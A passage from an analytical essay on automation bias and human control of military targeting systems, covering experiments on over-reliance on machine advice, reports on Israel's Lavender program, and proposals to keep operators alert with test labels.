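Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike can do. Participants still changed their identification in most cases when the robot disagreed, and in about two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent in their first answers to about 50 per cent after the robot's advice, which is no better than chance.

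The participants were not soldiers in a command post, and they saw each picture so briefly that they had reason to doubt their memory. They also received no feedback from the robot that would have revealed its poor record. The experiment is good evidence that a person's approval can fail to improve a decision, or even make it worse, when the person is unsure and cannot check the advice, but it does not give an error rate for trained crews.

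Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on it. Michael Horowitz, who later presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn ran an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore increase an operator's confidence without improving their judgement.

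In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants during the war in Gaza. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for its analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, people approved every attack but had no time to find out which names were wrong.

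### What better machines change

The early technical reasons for human control have weakened most. Computers can now fly an aircraft to a distant target and recognise many kinds of vehicle, so poor machine vision alone is no longer enough reason to keep a person at the controls of an aircraft. It is still a considerable reason for human control of vehicles on rough ground. The argument that machines cannot reliably identify targets has weakened only partly, because even a clear picture may not show whose tank it is or whether its crew wants to surrender.

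Harmon and Gage's concern about sabotage is as valid now as it was then. Their example of the nun also still applies, because an enemy can study even a better program to find out what it has learned to spare. Everett's argument for keeping people who can deal with surprises still holds for the same reason, although the Vincennes incident shows that people under pressure may not notice a surprise.

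In 1984 the danger was that commanders would reject robots after an early failure. The concern now is that operators will trust machines too much, as the Patriot crews did, and more accurate machines could make this worse. An officer who checks 20 aircraft labels a day will see about one mistake a day if the computer mislabels one aircraft in 20, and will learn what mistakes look like. If the computer mislabels one in 2,000, the officer will see a mistake about every 100 days, after approving nearly 2,000 correct labels.

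Airport baggage screeners have a similar problem, because very few suitcases contain a gun. Their X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a fake weapon to the scan of a real bag, which keeps the screeners attentive and measures how many of these images they miss. An army could also test its officers with false labels, provided that nobody could fire a real missile during the test.
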